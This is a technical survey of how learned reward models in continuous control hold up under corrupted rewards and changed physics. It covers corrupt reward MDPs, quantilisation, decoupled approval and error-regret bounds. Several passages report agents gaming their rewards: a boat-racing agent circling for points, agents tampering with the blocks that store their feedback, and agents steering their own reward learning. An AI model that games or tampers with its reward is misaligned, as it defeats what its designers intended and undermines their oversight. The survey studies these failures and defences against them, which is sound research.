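# Robustness of learned reward models to corrupted rewards and changed dynamics in continuous control

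## How control agents learn from rewards, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use this method to build controllers for simulated and physical robots, such as legged machines and grasping arms, but for many of these tasks nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Engineers would have to define the reward in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often produce behaviour that scores well but does not satisfy the person who wrote it.

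A common alternative is to learn the reward as well. Researchers train a neural network, called the learned reward model, on human comparisons, demonstrations or recorded scores, and then train the agent on the network's output. Noise, mistakes or sabotage can make the learned reward inaccurate. The robot can also face physics that differ from those in the data, such as a heavier body or a slippery floor. Researchers who study robustness measure how much of the intended performance remains under these conditions, and which defences help.

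### A walking robot

In Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a standard test task, the agent controls a flat, two-legged robot with seven body parts and six hinges in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Every 0.008 seconds the agent receives 17 numbers (the height and angle of the torso, six joint angles and nine velocities) and sets six torques, each between −1 and 1.

Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the dynamics, which is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. For the walker, the dynamics are the simulated physics. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The walker's reward at each step is

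$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

where 1 is a bonus for staying upright, $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second, and the last term is a small charge for large torques $a$. At three metres per second with every motor at full torque, a step earns 3.994. A robot that merely stands earns about 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, and ends early if the torso sinks below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian.

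The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The agent's aim is a policy $\pi$ with a high expected return $J(\pi)$. What matters in the end is the return under the true reward, meaning the score that the designer wants maximised. The agent may never see it. During training it receives the observed reward, which may be corrupt. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, therefore measure performance by regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible policy:

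$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)$$

Suppose the best walker collects 4,000 points of true reward in an undiscounted episode, while a robot trained on a faulty reward stands still and collects 1,000. The regret is 3,000, no matter how high the robot scored on the faulty reward.

Control is continuous when states and actions are real-valued vectors, as they are here, even though time advances in steps. No table can list every posture and torque, so the agent uses neural networks that generalise from the postures in its data to others. A learned reward model generalises in the same way and will output a number for any posture.

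Three training algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects fresh episodes with the current policy and limits how far each update can move it. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls PPO too sample-inefficient for learning on real hardware. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) also reuses stored experience, but trains a deterministic policy and uses the lower of two estimates of future reward to counter overestimation. The networks that estimate future reward from a state and action are called critics. Because a critic's estimate for one state includes the estimated value of the next, a false reward also raises or lowers the estimates for the states that lead to it.

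### Three ways to learn a reward

The most direct way to learn a reward model is regression on recorded scores. Each stretch of behaviour has a score, and the model $\hat r$ is trained to minimise the squared difference between that score and the sum of its predicted rewards over the stretch. Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017 with exact scores from the simulator, and on continuous control tasks it worked much worse than learning from comparisons. They suggested that the scale of rewards varied too much for the regression to fit well. They also found that people give consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent scores.

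Preference learning starts from such comparisons. A person watches two short clips of the robot, of one or two seconds each in the 2017 experiments, and picks the better one. That judgement is a preference label. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links labels to rewards. Write $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the sums of $\hat r$ over the two clips. The predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is

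$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{S_2-S_1}}$$

and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum \big(\, y \ln P(1 \succ 2) + (1-y)\ln P(2 \succ 1) \,\big)$$

over all labelled pairs, with $y=1$ if the person chose clip 1 and $y=0$ if the person chose clip 2.

If the current model gives a clip of steady walking a total of 3 and a clip of stumbling a total of 2, it predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the steady walk. The loss is 0.31 if the label agrees and 1.31 if the person clicks the wrong button. The training step on the gap $S_1 - S_2$ is proportional to 0.27 after the correct label and to 0.73, in the opposite direction, after the wrong one. The wrong label therefore has 2.7 times the effect, and this ratio grows exponentially with the gap, so wrong labels do the most harm on pairs that the model already ranks confidently. Christiano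 and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability at 5% or more and limits the loss from a single label to about 3.

Agents trained with 700 human labels per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks, although their training was less stable. A later paper, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, describes binary preferences as ambiguous and noisy in practice and proposes richer feedback instead.

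The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no prediction for clips of equal length. It can, however, change the best policy in a task where a fall ends the episode. Falling at once may be the best option if every step has a negative reward, but adding enough to make every reward positive makes staying upright worthwhile. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a mean of zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, because ending an episode when the robot falls reveals part of the goal even when the reward is hidden.

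Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from demonstrations. In the version that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on, a trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions has probability

$$p_\theta(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\; e^{\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)}$$

and the fit chooses the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the expert's trajectories most likely. This assumes that the expert acts optimally or close to it. If the expert limps, the fitted reward will favour limping. The formula also contains the dynamics, $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not. A reward from demonstrations is therefore an explanation of behaviour under one particular physics.

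### From true reward to policy

The reward signal passes through several stages between the designer's intention and the finished policy, and an error can enter at each. A reward channel is corrupted if the signal changes along this path.

Errors can first enter through the sensors. A simulator provides the walker's exact speed, but a physical robot has to estimate it. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robust control, treats errors in the observed state separately from errors in the observed reward. The two are separate when the environment supplies the reward, but a learned reward model computes the reward from the state, so a faulty tilt sensor also produces a faulty reward. Software bugs can cause errors at the same point. Before version 5 of Walker2D, a bug in the default settings gave the upright bonus on every step, including the one on which the robot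 fell. The effect was small because the episode then ended, so each fall earned only one undeserved point.

Errors can enter next through the labels, because people make mistakes and cannot see everything that affects the reward. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalty from their benchmark rewards because torques are not visible in video clips, so people could not have conveyed it by comparing clips. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) describes label errors by a probability of flipping the correct answer. This probability can be the same for every pair, or it can depend on what the clips contain, for example rising as the two clips become more alike.

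Even when the labels are correct, the dataset is limited. Its coverage is the extent to which it represents the states and actions that a policy would visit. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Poor coverage is harder to fix in offline reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from a fixed dataset.

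The fitted model adds its own errors, since a finite network trained on finite data has to fill gaps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the training loss measures how well the model compares trajectories, but the model is then used to train a policy. A model can therefore be good at comparing the clips in its dataset and still lead to a poor policy.

The last component is the optimiser, the algorithm that improves the policy. It changes the policy to increase the observed reward, even where that reward is too high by mistake. Everitt and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets. It scored highly but lost the race every time. Fresh labels on the agent's current behaviour can correct such errors, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues kept collecting them during training. But *Pitfalls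 of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent that learns its reward function while optimising it may steer the learning towards one that is easier to satisfy.

Optimisers can also contain bookkeeping errors. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the software library that includes Walker2D, distinguishes episodes that end because the robot fell from those that end because time ran out. The future value is zero after a fall but not after a time-out. With γ = 0.99, a walker earning 4 points per step when time runs out would collect about 400 more points of discounted reward if it kept walking. Code that treats the time-out as a fall trains the critic on a future value of zero, even though every reward was correct.

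### Four kinds of wrong reward

The pattern of an error affects the outcome more than where the error enters. The mildest pattern is zero-mean noise, which is random error that averages out. If each of the walker's rewards has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the total over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 32, compared with a return of nearly 4,000. Averaging over more episodes reduces the error further.

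Systematic error does not average out. Suppose a speed estimate mistakes forward lean for movement and adds 0.5 points to the reward at each step when the torso tips forward. A robot that leans for all 1,000 steps of an episode gains 500 extra points, and more data only makes the model fit the wrong value more precisely. A reward that differs from the true reward in a consistent direction, as this one does, is called misspecified.

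Some false rewards are rare and confined to particular states. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. A similar case for the walker would be a dataset of 100,000 steps in which one odd pose triggered a false reading of 100 ten times. The average error per step is below 0.01, so a check on average accuracy would find almost nothing. Yet a policy that learns to hold the pose collects 100 points per step instead of 4. Everitt and colleagues note that assuming a small maximum gap between true and observed reward, though natural, fails in all of their examples. Their formal model instead lets the corruption depend on the state.

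In a deliberate attack, an adversary chooses the errors. Gu and colleagues treat this as a game between the agent and an adversary who may alter signals within set limits. An attacker who can flip a hundred labels will choose the pairs where the flips do the most damage, so an algorithm's tolerance of a hundred random flips is weak evidence that it is safe from attack.

Mistaken preference labels do not fit this scheme well. Even flips at a uniform rate differ from zero-mean noise, because they shrink large reward gaps much more than small ones. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and 20% of the labels then flip at random, a true gap of 1 between two clips fits best as 0.57, and a gap of 6 as 1.38. The order survives, but a policy that has to trade speed against the risk of falling also depends on the sizes of the gaps. Flips that depend on the content of the clips can do more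 harm, by reversing the order for whole classes of behaviour.

### Potential-based shaping

A learned reward can also differ from the true one without doing any harm. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the main case, potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with Φ = 0 at terminal states, and add

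$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, every intermediate term cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right is zero at a terminal state and approaches zero as an episode gets longer. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not control. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount from a given starting state, so their ranking does not change.

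Other bonuses lack this protection. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, recounts an experiment in which an agent on a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles. A potential-based bonus prevents this because, in the undiscounted case, the gains and losses around any closed loop sum to zero. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the task, any other change to the reward, except rescaling by a positive factor, may produce a best policy that is worse under the original reward.

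Shaping matters for learned rewards because the data often cannot show whether it is present. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited data would determine about the reward in MDPs with finitely many states. Exact scores for whole episodes cannot rule out shaping whose potential is zero at the start, and they do not determine the reward of transitions that never occur. Demonstrations cannot rule out any shaping. Bradley-Terry comparisons between fragments of every length determine the most, fixing the reward of every possible transition. They can do this because the labeller makes errors, and how often the labeller picks the worse fragment shows how much better the other one is. The result requires errors of exactly the Bradley-Terry form, which real labellers are unlikely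 to make.

### Changed physics

Dynamics are perturbed when the physics at test or deployment differ from those in training. Gu and colleagues vary masses, limb lengths, gravity and wind, for example by lengthening a robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. Walker2D's dynamics changed by accident. Up to version 4, its left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9. Version 5 set both to 1.9, so the right foot now slides less and needs more force to move.

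The friction change differs from a corrupted reward because the reward formula still scores speed, posture and torque as the designer intended. The error is in the policy, whose torques suit a slippery right foot, and more training in the new physics can fix it. With a corrupted reward, the policy may handle the physics perfectly and still produce the wrong behavior, and further training makes that worse. Version 5 also fixed the bonus bug, so anyone who trains a walker on version 4 and scores it on version 5 changes both the physics and the reward. With the default settings, the bug changed the score by at most one point per episode, so a large drop suggests that the physics is the cause. If the reward had changed by more, it would be impossible to separate the two causes from the score alone.

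A learned reward can suffer from corrupted rewards and changed dynamics at once, and changed dynamics can themselves cause reward errors. On the new floor, the walker takes up gaits that no labeller saw, so the reward model has to extrapolate and its errors grow even though the data is unchanged. Fu and colleagues show that when a reward is learned from demonstrations, a shaping term that left the optimal policy unchanged under the old dynamics may alter it under new ones. Retraining on the true reward under the new dynamics helps to separate the causes. If that policy walks well and the one trained on the learned reward does not, the problem lies in the learned reward.

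## Theory: when the true reward can be recovered from corrupted data

Retraining on the true reward requires someone to be able to compute it, which is usually possible only in a simulator. A robot working in a house has only the observed reward. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues asked what such an agent, or its designers, would need to know about the corruption for the agent to perform well on the true reward, and later researchers have built on their model.

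### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt and colleagues add one component to an ordinary MDP, a corruption function $C$ that turns the true reward of each state into the reward that the agent observes. Their corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) has finitely many states, actions and reward values, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If state $s$ has the true reward $\dot R(s)$, the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

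and the state is corrupt if the two differ. For the household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower, $C_s$ turns any true reward into 1 in the shower and changes nothing in the other rooms. The function stays the same over time, so the shower gives the same false reading on every visit.

The agent is given only a class of CRMDPs that includes the one it is in. It is scored by its worst-case regret, which is its highest regret across that class. Regret per step lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the agent gets almost no reward while the best policy gets the maximum at every step.

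### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the designers do not rule out any combination of true reward function and corruption function, every policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. Their proof pairs each CRMDP with a mirror image.

Every CRMDP $\mu$ has a mirror image $\mu^-$ with the same dynamics but with true reward $1-\dot R(s)$, so the best states in $\mu$ are the worst in $\mu^-$. The corruption function of $\mu^-$ is $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$, which undoes the reversal and then applies the original corruption, so every state has the same observed reward in $\mu$ and $\mu^-$.

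An agent chooses its actions based on what it observes, so it behaves the same way in $\mu$ and $\mu^-$. The two true rewards of any state add up to 1, so a policy that earns an expected total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in $\mu$ earns $t-G$ in $\mu^-$.

Now let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in $\mu$. The policy that earns the least in $\mu$ earns the most in the mirror image, namely $t-m$. A policy that earns $G$ in $\mu$ thus has the regrets

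$$M-G \ \text{ in } \mu \qquad\text{and}\qquad (t-m)-(t-G) = G-m \ \text{ in } \mu^-$$

These add up to $M-m$ whatever $G$ is, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$ or more. The worst policy in $\mu$ has regret exactly $M-m$. Applying the argument to the CRMDP with the largest $M-m$ gives the theorem.

Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy earns 90 and the worst earns 10. A policy that earns 70 has a regret of 20 under the original reward function and 60 under its mirror image. A policy that earns 50 has a regret of 40 under both. The two regrets always sum to 80, so the best way to hedge is to split them evenly, which gives the factor of one half.

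The robot's data cannot determine whether the shower reward is false, or whether the shower reward is correct and the reward for baking cakes is false. Any guarantee therefore requires an assumption about the corruption. The theorem also applies to worst-case training over an uncertainty set, unless the set excludes some of the mirror images.

### Why reasoning about corruption is not enough

Everitt and colleagues next make the problem much easier by assuming that the designers know some states to be safe and that at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and that high rewards are common. For any threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

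They then compare two idealised agents. One maximises the observed reward. The other maximises the expected true reward, using the observed reward only as evidence to update a prior belief about which CRMDP it is in as it explores. With $n$ risky states, of which at least two may be corrupt, both agents can suffer a time-averaged regret of $1 - 1/n$.

To see why, suppose a robot can move freely between five rooms with observed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. After one visit to each room, it has all the data it will ever get. Suppose it then believes that the room with an observed reward of 1 is best. All five observations may be correct, or the true rewards of the 0.2 and 1 rooms may be swapped. The assumptions allow the swap because it corrupts only two rooms and leaves high rewards as common as before. The robot observes the same numbers in both cases, so it settles in the same room.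 If the rewards are swapped, it receives 0.2 per step instead of 1, and its regret is 0.8, or $1-1/5$. With 100 rooms, the regret would be $1-1/100$, or 0.99.

The construction works whichever room the robot prefers, and it requires only that the prior give the robot a single favourite, as almost every prior does. But it is a worst case, and the second agent may still do well on average if the designers know which faults are likely and build that into the prior. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on reasoning alone, without data that could expose the false reading.

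### Decoupled feedback

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the robot's sensor, the robot cannot check the shower's reward from anywhere else. With decoupled feedback, an agent in state $s$ learns the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$, which may differ from $s$. For instance, while standing in the kitchen, the robot could ask a person how good it is to stand in the shower.

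Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state.

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | state 1 pays 0 | state 2 pays 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | state 1 pays 0, state 2 pays 1 | state 1 pays 0, state 2 pays 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both readings false. With decoupled feedback, it gets the pair (0, 1) from both states, so any other answer would make both states corrupt, violating the assumption.

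In general, the agent can recover a state's true reward if it can observe that state from at least one safe state, or from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ are corrupt. The second condition works by majority vote. If one state is corrupt and the agent observes the reward from three states, at least two of the observations are correct and therefore agree. Two observations would not be enough if they disagreed, but in the two-state example they happen to agree, so the agent can recover the true reward.

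If one of these conditions holds for every state, the time-averaged regret of the agent that reasons about corruption tends to zero. The proof assumes that the agent moves at random until it has made every observation from every state, and bounds the expected time by $4D|A|^{2D}|S|^3$ steps, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states and $D$ is the travel time between the two states furthest apart. For a five-by-five grid with five actions and $D=8$, that is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. A directed search would need far fewer, so the bound is little guide to how long this takes in practice.

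A majority vote helps with errors that depend on where the observer is, such as a sensor that fails in one room, but not with errors that depend on the thing observed. Three labellers who watch the same video of a walking robot all miss the motor torques, so a majority vote repeats the mistake. Everitt and colleagues suggest that human misjudgements need different assumptions. Learning from demonstrations can also fail. In one of their examples, an agent learns by watching a person but misperceives the person's actions in one of two states. It cannot tell whether the person likes that state or its own perception is faulty. If it assigns faults a low probability, it stays in that state permanently and incurs the maximum regret.

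Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, adapted the idea for neural networks. At each step their agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and only the rated action becomes more or less likely. Suppose the action it carries out tampers with the rating device and adds 100 to the score. The extra 100 points go to whichever action is being rated, so on average they favour no action over another. In the policy-gradient version, the false bonus multiplies $\nabla \log \pi(k\mid s)$, where $k$ is the rated action. This gradient averages to zero over actions drawn from the policy, so the bonus drops out of the expected update. This holds only if tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. If tampering left the device stuck at its maximum, the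 ratings would contain no information about the true reward.

In their 2020 experiments, agents collected apples in a simulated 3D room and could also push the blocks that stored their feedback. An ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned a mean true return of 1.0. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered in 6% and earned 13.7, close to the 6% and 14.8 of an agent whose feedback was out of reach. An agent trained on ratings without decoupling tampered in 18% and earned 13.4, so much of the gain came from the switch to ratings. A network trained on the true reward supplied those ratings in place of a fallible person, and most results average only two runs.

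### Quantilisation

Often the agent has only one source of information about the reward. For these cases, Everitt and colleagues use quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

Suppose 1 state in 100 is corrupt, high rewards are as common as before, and δ is 0.9. At least 10 states then qualify. In the worst case the corrupt state is one of exactly 10 and truly pays nothing. The agent still has a 90% chance of picking a state that pays 0.9 or more, so it expects at least 0.81 per step, and its regret is at most 0.19. For $q$ corrupt states out of $|S|$, the same reasoning gives

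$$\text{regret per step} \;\le\; 1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,|S|}\right)$$

A higher threshold selects better states but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which gives a bound of

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

With 2 corrupt states in 100 the bound is 0.26, whereas the two idealised agents can suffer 0.99.

Random choice helps because optimisation leads the agent to the states where the reward is too high. It would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random. The kind of randomness also matters, because occasional random actions give an agent little protection if most actions lead to the corrupt state. The quantilising agent picks a state at random from a list, so the number of routes to each state makes no difference.

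Everitt and colleagues tested this in 2017 on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They compared quantilisation with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and with a softmax version that chooses randomly but favours actions with higher estimates. The table gives the average true reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps.

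| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did much better with two or four goals, though their results varied widely between runs. With one goal, all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one, so each agent should earn about 0.45. The lower scores are probably due to how the experiment approximated the method. The grids also break the assumption that high rewards are common, since most tiles give a reward of 0.1, so the regret bound does not apply to them.

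A walking robot cannot stay in one state and keep earning reward. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that samples from policies chosen so that no two earn their reward in the same states. But this agent would have to evaluate every possible policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested a workable version of quantilization that ranks human demonstrations by the available reward and imitates only the top fraction. Imitating the top 1% makes any behaviour at most 100 times as frequent as it was in the demonstrations, so a harmful act that occurs once in 10,000 demonstrations could occur as often as once in 100 attempts. The guarantee assumes that the demonstrations are adequate and that the available reward never underrates behaviour by more than a known amount.

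One of Carey's tasks used Hopper, a one-legged robot in MuJoCo. The true reward was for staying up and moving forward, but the agents received a reward for leaning forward. An agent trained with PPO leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisation, which here meant imitating the top 1% of demonstrations, earned substantially more true reward than imitating all of them, even though the guarantee did not cover this task. In a pinball game that the guarantee did cover, quantilisation did somewhat worse than plain imitation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a further objection, that a designer can keep tightening the threshold and see apparent improvement while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

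### Low error, high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied when a learned reward model's low error on test data guarantees low regret. The data follow a distribution $D$ over pairs of states and actions. The model's error is its average absolute difference from the true reward under $D$, divided by the true reward's range. The agent adopts the best policy for the learned reward, and its regret is measured under the true reward, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call $D$ safe for an error ε and a regret limit $L$ if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a regret below $L$. A single model that meets the error limit but leads to a regret of $L$ or more makes $D$ unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

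Their positive result is that if $D$ covers every state and action, a small enough error always guarantees low regret. It is enough that

$$\varepsilon \;<\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of returns}}{\text{range of rewards}}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

and this bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. The difficulty is the minimum. The rarest action in the rarest state determines how accurate the whole model has to be for the guarantee to apply.

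In a simple example, a robot chooses once between walking, which has a true reward of 1, standing, which has 0.5, and diving to the floor, which has 0. These actions make up 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the data respectively. The reward model is exact for walking and standing but scores a dive at 1.1. Its average error is 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011, or about 0.1% of the reward range. A policy that maximises the predicted reward dives every time, which gives a regret of 1. Fluri and colleagues call this combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch. With a single choice the discount factor cancels, so the formula guarantees a regret below 0.5 for any error below 0.001 × 0.5/√2, or about 0.00035. The actual limit in this example is 0.001, because the smallest error that makes a dive look as good as walking comes from overrating dives by 1. If dives had made up 10% of the data, scoring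 them at 1.1 would have produced an error of 0.11, which a routine test would reveal.

Dives are 1,000 times as frequent under the policy that always dives as in the data, so an average error of 0.0011 grows to 1.1. Several proofs from 2026 express this growth as a coverage factor. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the reward error in terms of the model's training error and how far the policy moves from the training data. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), the corresponding factor can be arbitrarily large even when the reward error is bounded. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves with a lower bound that no method can avoid such growth in the worst case.

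The negative result of Fluri and colleagues starts with a fixed error ε. For any ε, the data are unsafe if some policy with a regret of at least $L$ uses only states and actions that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can then greatly overestimate the reward for those states and actions while being exact everywhere else. In some tasks no data distribution is safe. Suppose ε is 1% and there are 100 bad policies that have no state-action pair in common. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one policy has a share of 1% or less. Such policies are easy to find when torques are continuous, because a hundred policies could each apply a slightly different constant torque to the knee and fall over.

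### What regularising the policy changes

A common safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from a trusted reference policy. With a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty of weight λ, the best policy for a single choice picks each action with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\; e^{\hat r(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the reference policy uses the three gaits as often as they occur in the data, and λ is 0.1. If the model scores a dive at 1.1, the robot now dives only 0.3% of the time, so the penalty prevents the failure. If the model instead scores a dive at 2, the robot dives 96% of the time, even though the model's average error is still only 0.002. Raising λ to 1 brings the dives back to 0.3%, but the robot's expected true reward is then 0.97, hardly better than the reference policy's 0.95.

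Fluri and colleagues prove in general that if the data cover everything and the reference policy leaves room for improvement, a small enough error guarantees that the regularised policy has less regret than the reference policy. They also prove that for any fixed penalty weight, the data are unsafe if the worst behaviour is rare enough in them. A similar result holds for single-step tasks with Bradley-Terry comparisons and a KL penalty. So regularisation means a larger false reward is needed to cause a failure, but it does not rule failure out.

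In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri cautions that this is a worst-case analysis and that deep learning often does better than the worst case. A neural network trained on many falls may well give a new kind of fall a low score. The theorems do not show how often trained reward models make the dangerous kind of error, so experiments have to measure that.

### Where the assumptions fail in continuous control

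The state of the two-legged walker consists of 17 real numbers, and the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. The agent cannot visit every state, as a quantilising agent must, or collect votes on each one. Everitt and colleagues left infinite state spaces as an open problem. The agent would have to generalise from the states it has seen, so one false reading could also distort its estimates for similar states.

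Counting corrupt states doesn't work in continuous control either, because even a tiny region of false reward contains infinitely many states. The region's volume is a poor substitute, since a policy can spend all its time inside a small region. Continuous actions cause a similar problem for Carey's version of quantilisation. Any exact torque has probability zero under a smooth distribution of demonstrations, so the bound gives no protection to a policy that always picks a single best torque, as TD3's does.

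*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) replaces the count with the assumption that true rewards are smooth. The true rewards of two states may differ by no more than the distance between them, on a scale that the designer supplies, and corrupt states must break this rule more badly than any clean state does. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they break the rule and removes the worst ones until no violations remain. In one grid, a corrupt corner had an observed reward of 11 and a tile next to it had 6, a difference of 5 over a distance of 1. PPO earned a true reward of 48 when trained on the corrupted rewards. With the algorithm, it earned 64, the same as when trained on the true rewards, but needed about twice as many episodes.

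A smoothness assumption suits a robot's speed and posture better than a count does. But the walker's true reward drops suddenly when it falls, and the algorithm could flag that drop as corruption. A sensor that records forward lean as speed inflates the reward gradually over a wide range of postures, so the algorithm could miss the corruption. The full algorithm also needs a finite list of all states. A version that works on one trajectory at a time needs the stronger assumption that the corrupt states stand out within every trajectory.

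Safe states are plausible for some hardware faults. For example, engineers can calibrate a speed sensor in a laboratory and trust its readings there. A learned reward model has no equivalent safe state, because a single network computes the reward for every state. The network gives a fall the same wrong score whether it is queried during the fall or while the robot stands safely in the laboratory. More observers help only if their errors are independent, and copies of one network share all their errors.

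Full coverage is the least realistic assumption. Dividing each of the walker's 17 state variables and 6 torques into ten intervals gives 10²³ combinations. Even if the data were spread evenly, each combination would have a probability of 10⁻²³, and the formula would guarantee a regret below one half only if the average reward error were below about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. This calculation overstates the practical difficulty, because most of the combinations are physically impossible or irrelevant to walking, but nobody knows in advance which ones an optimiser will find.

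Whether a dataset is safe also depends on the dynamics. For finite MDPs, Fluri and colleagues show that a data distribution is safe exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities, whose coefficients depend on the true reward, the dynamics and which policies have high regret. If the floor becomes more slippery, different policies fall over and visit different states, so a dataset that was safe on the old floor may be unsafe on the new one.

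## Theory: what worst-case training guarantees

In worst-case training, designers define an uncertainty set, which contains the rewards or dynamics they consider possible. They look for the policy whose worst-case performance over that set is best. A Markov decision process with such a set is called a robust MDP.

### The robust objective

For uncertain rewards, the robust objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\tilde r \in U} \; J(\pi, \tilde r)$$

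where $U$ is the uncertainty set and $J(\pi,\tilde r)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the reward $\tilde r$. For uncertain dynamics, the minimum runs over a set of transition rules $\tilde p$ instead. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imagined adversary picks the worst reward in the set.

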